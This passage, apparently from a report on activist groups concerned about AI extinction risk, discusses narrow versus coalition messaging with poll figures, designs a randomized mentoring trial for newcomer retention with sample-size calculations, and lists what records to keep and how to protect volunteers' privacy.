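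Taking on more issues can also make a group more partisan. Kiley, Shepard and colleagues (2026) found in *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* that 75 percent of Democratic voters dislike officials who support local data centers, compared with 44 percent of Republican voters. A conservative who joined out of concern about extinction might feel out of place in a coalition that spends most of its time on the environment.

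But the extinction message no longer appeals equally to liberals and conservatives either. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were worried about this in 2023. By 2026 the figures were 61 and 44 percent.

For a group that exists to prevent extinction, a narrow message seems better for keeping volunteers on that work, although the evidence is indirect. A narrow message appeals to fewer people, but still to far more than any of these groups could train. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent of people were more worried about humans using AI to do harm, while 33 percent, or about a third of American adults, were more worried about autonomous AI. A coalition probably makes more sense for a group that needs a very large crowd on a particular day.

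An undecided group could send a random half of its newcomers a welcome message about extinction alone, and the other half one that also covers jobs and data centers. After a year, it should count how many from each half are still active and record what they are working on.

### A trial of personal mentors

Early personal contact is probably the most useful thing to test, because a group can change it within weeks and several of the predictions depend on it. The experiments so far have measured whether people came to one more event, not whether they kept volunteering. A trial could compare newcomers who get a personal mentor with newcomers who get the usual welcome:

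1. Each chapter includes everyone who comes to a first meeting during the trial and agrees to take part.
2. A computer randomly assigns each person a mentor or the usual welcome.
3. The mentor calls within a week, goes with the newcomer to the next meeting, helps her find a job and calls once a month after that.
4. Everyone else gets the chapter's normal emails and invitations.
5. Six months later, somebody who doesn't know which people had mentors checks who is still active.

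The chapters have to agree in advance on what "active" means, such as giving time at least twice in the sixth month. They should also count each newcomer in the group the computer chose, even if the mentor never calls or the newcomer doesn't want one. Moving those newcomers to the other group would bring back the problem that keen and sociable people end up with more company.

Suppose 40 percent of newcomers are still active after six months with the usual welcome, and the organizers hope that mentors would raise this to 50 percent. They might accept a 5 percent risk of seeing a difference when there is none, and want an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

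(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 384

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance. A slightly more cautious formula gives 388, so the trial needs about 390 people in each group, or 780 altogether. Detecting a rise from 40 to 45 percent would take about 1,530 people in each group.

A chapter that gets ten newcomers a month would take six and a half years to find 780 people. Thirteen such chapters could find them in six months and have results six months later. They would have to pool their data, which may be awkward for groups that compete for funding or have quarreled publicly.

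Finding enough mentors could be harder than finding newcomers. If each mentor looked after five people, the trial would need 78 mentors. If chapters gave mentors to only a third of newcomers, the trial would need about 290 people with mentors and 580 without, so 58 mentors would be enough. Some organizers may dislike withholding help from anyone, but a lottery is a fair way to assign mentors when a chapter has too few for everyone.

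Mentored newcomers will also make friends with unmentored ones, which would make the two groups more alike and hide some of the benefit of mentoring. Assigning whole chapters instead of individuals would mostly avoid this, but the trial would need many more people because members of the same chapter tend to stay or leave together.

The result could easily be unclear. If 43 percent of people with mentors and 40 percent of those without were still active, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 4 percentage points to a gain of 10. The trial should also track the mentors, because if mentoring kept 39 more newcomers but exhausted 30 experienced volunteers, the groups would be worse off than the main result suggested.

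### What to write down

Most of these tests are impossible without records, and a small group can keep enough of them in a spreadsheet. For each newcomer, it needs:

- the dates of sign-up and of the first activity
- how the person heard about the group, and who invited them, if anyone
- what worries them most about AI, when they expect a catastrophe, if ever, and how sure they are
- whether they take part locally, online or both
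- who in the group is responsible for keeping in touch with them
- whether they were active each month, and roughly how many hours they gave
- for those who stop, whether they are taking a break, have moved to another group or have given up the cause

The group should ask about worries and dates at the start, before people's experience in the group changes their answers. It should contact everyone who has stopped, once after six months and again after two years, to find those who were only taking a break.

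A leaked list of political activists can also do harm. A group can keep names and contact details in a separate file, use code numbers in the spreadsheet, and share only the coded version with other chapters. It should tell newcomers what it records and let them refuse. It should also count how many refuse, because if the least committed people are the most likely to refuse, the retention rate will look better than it is.
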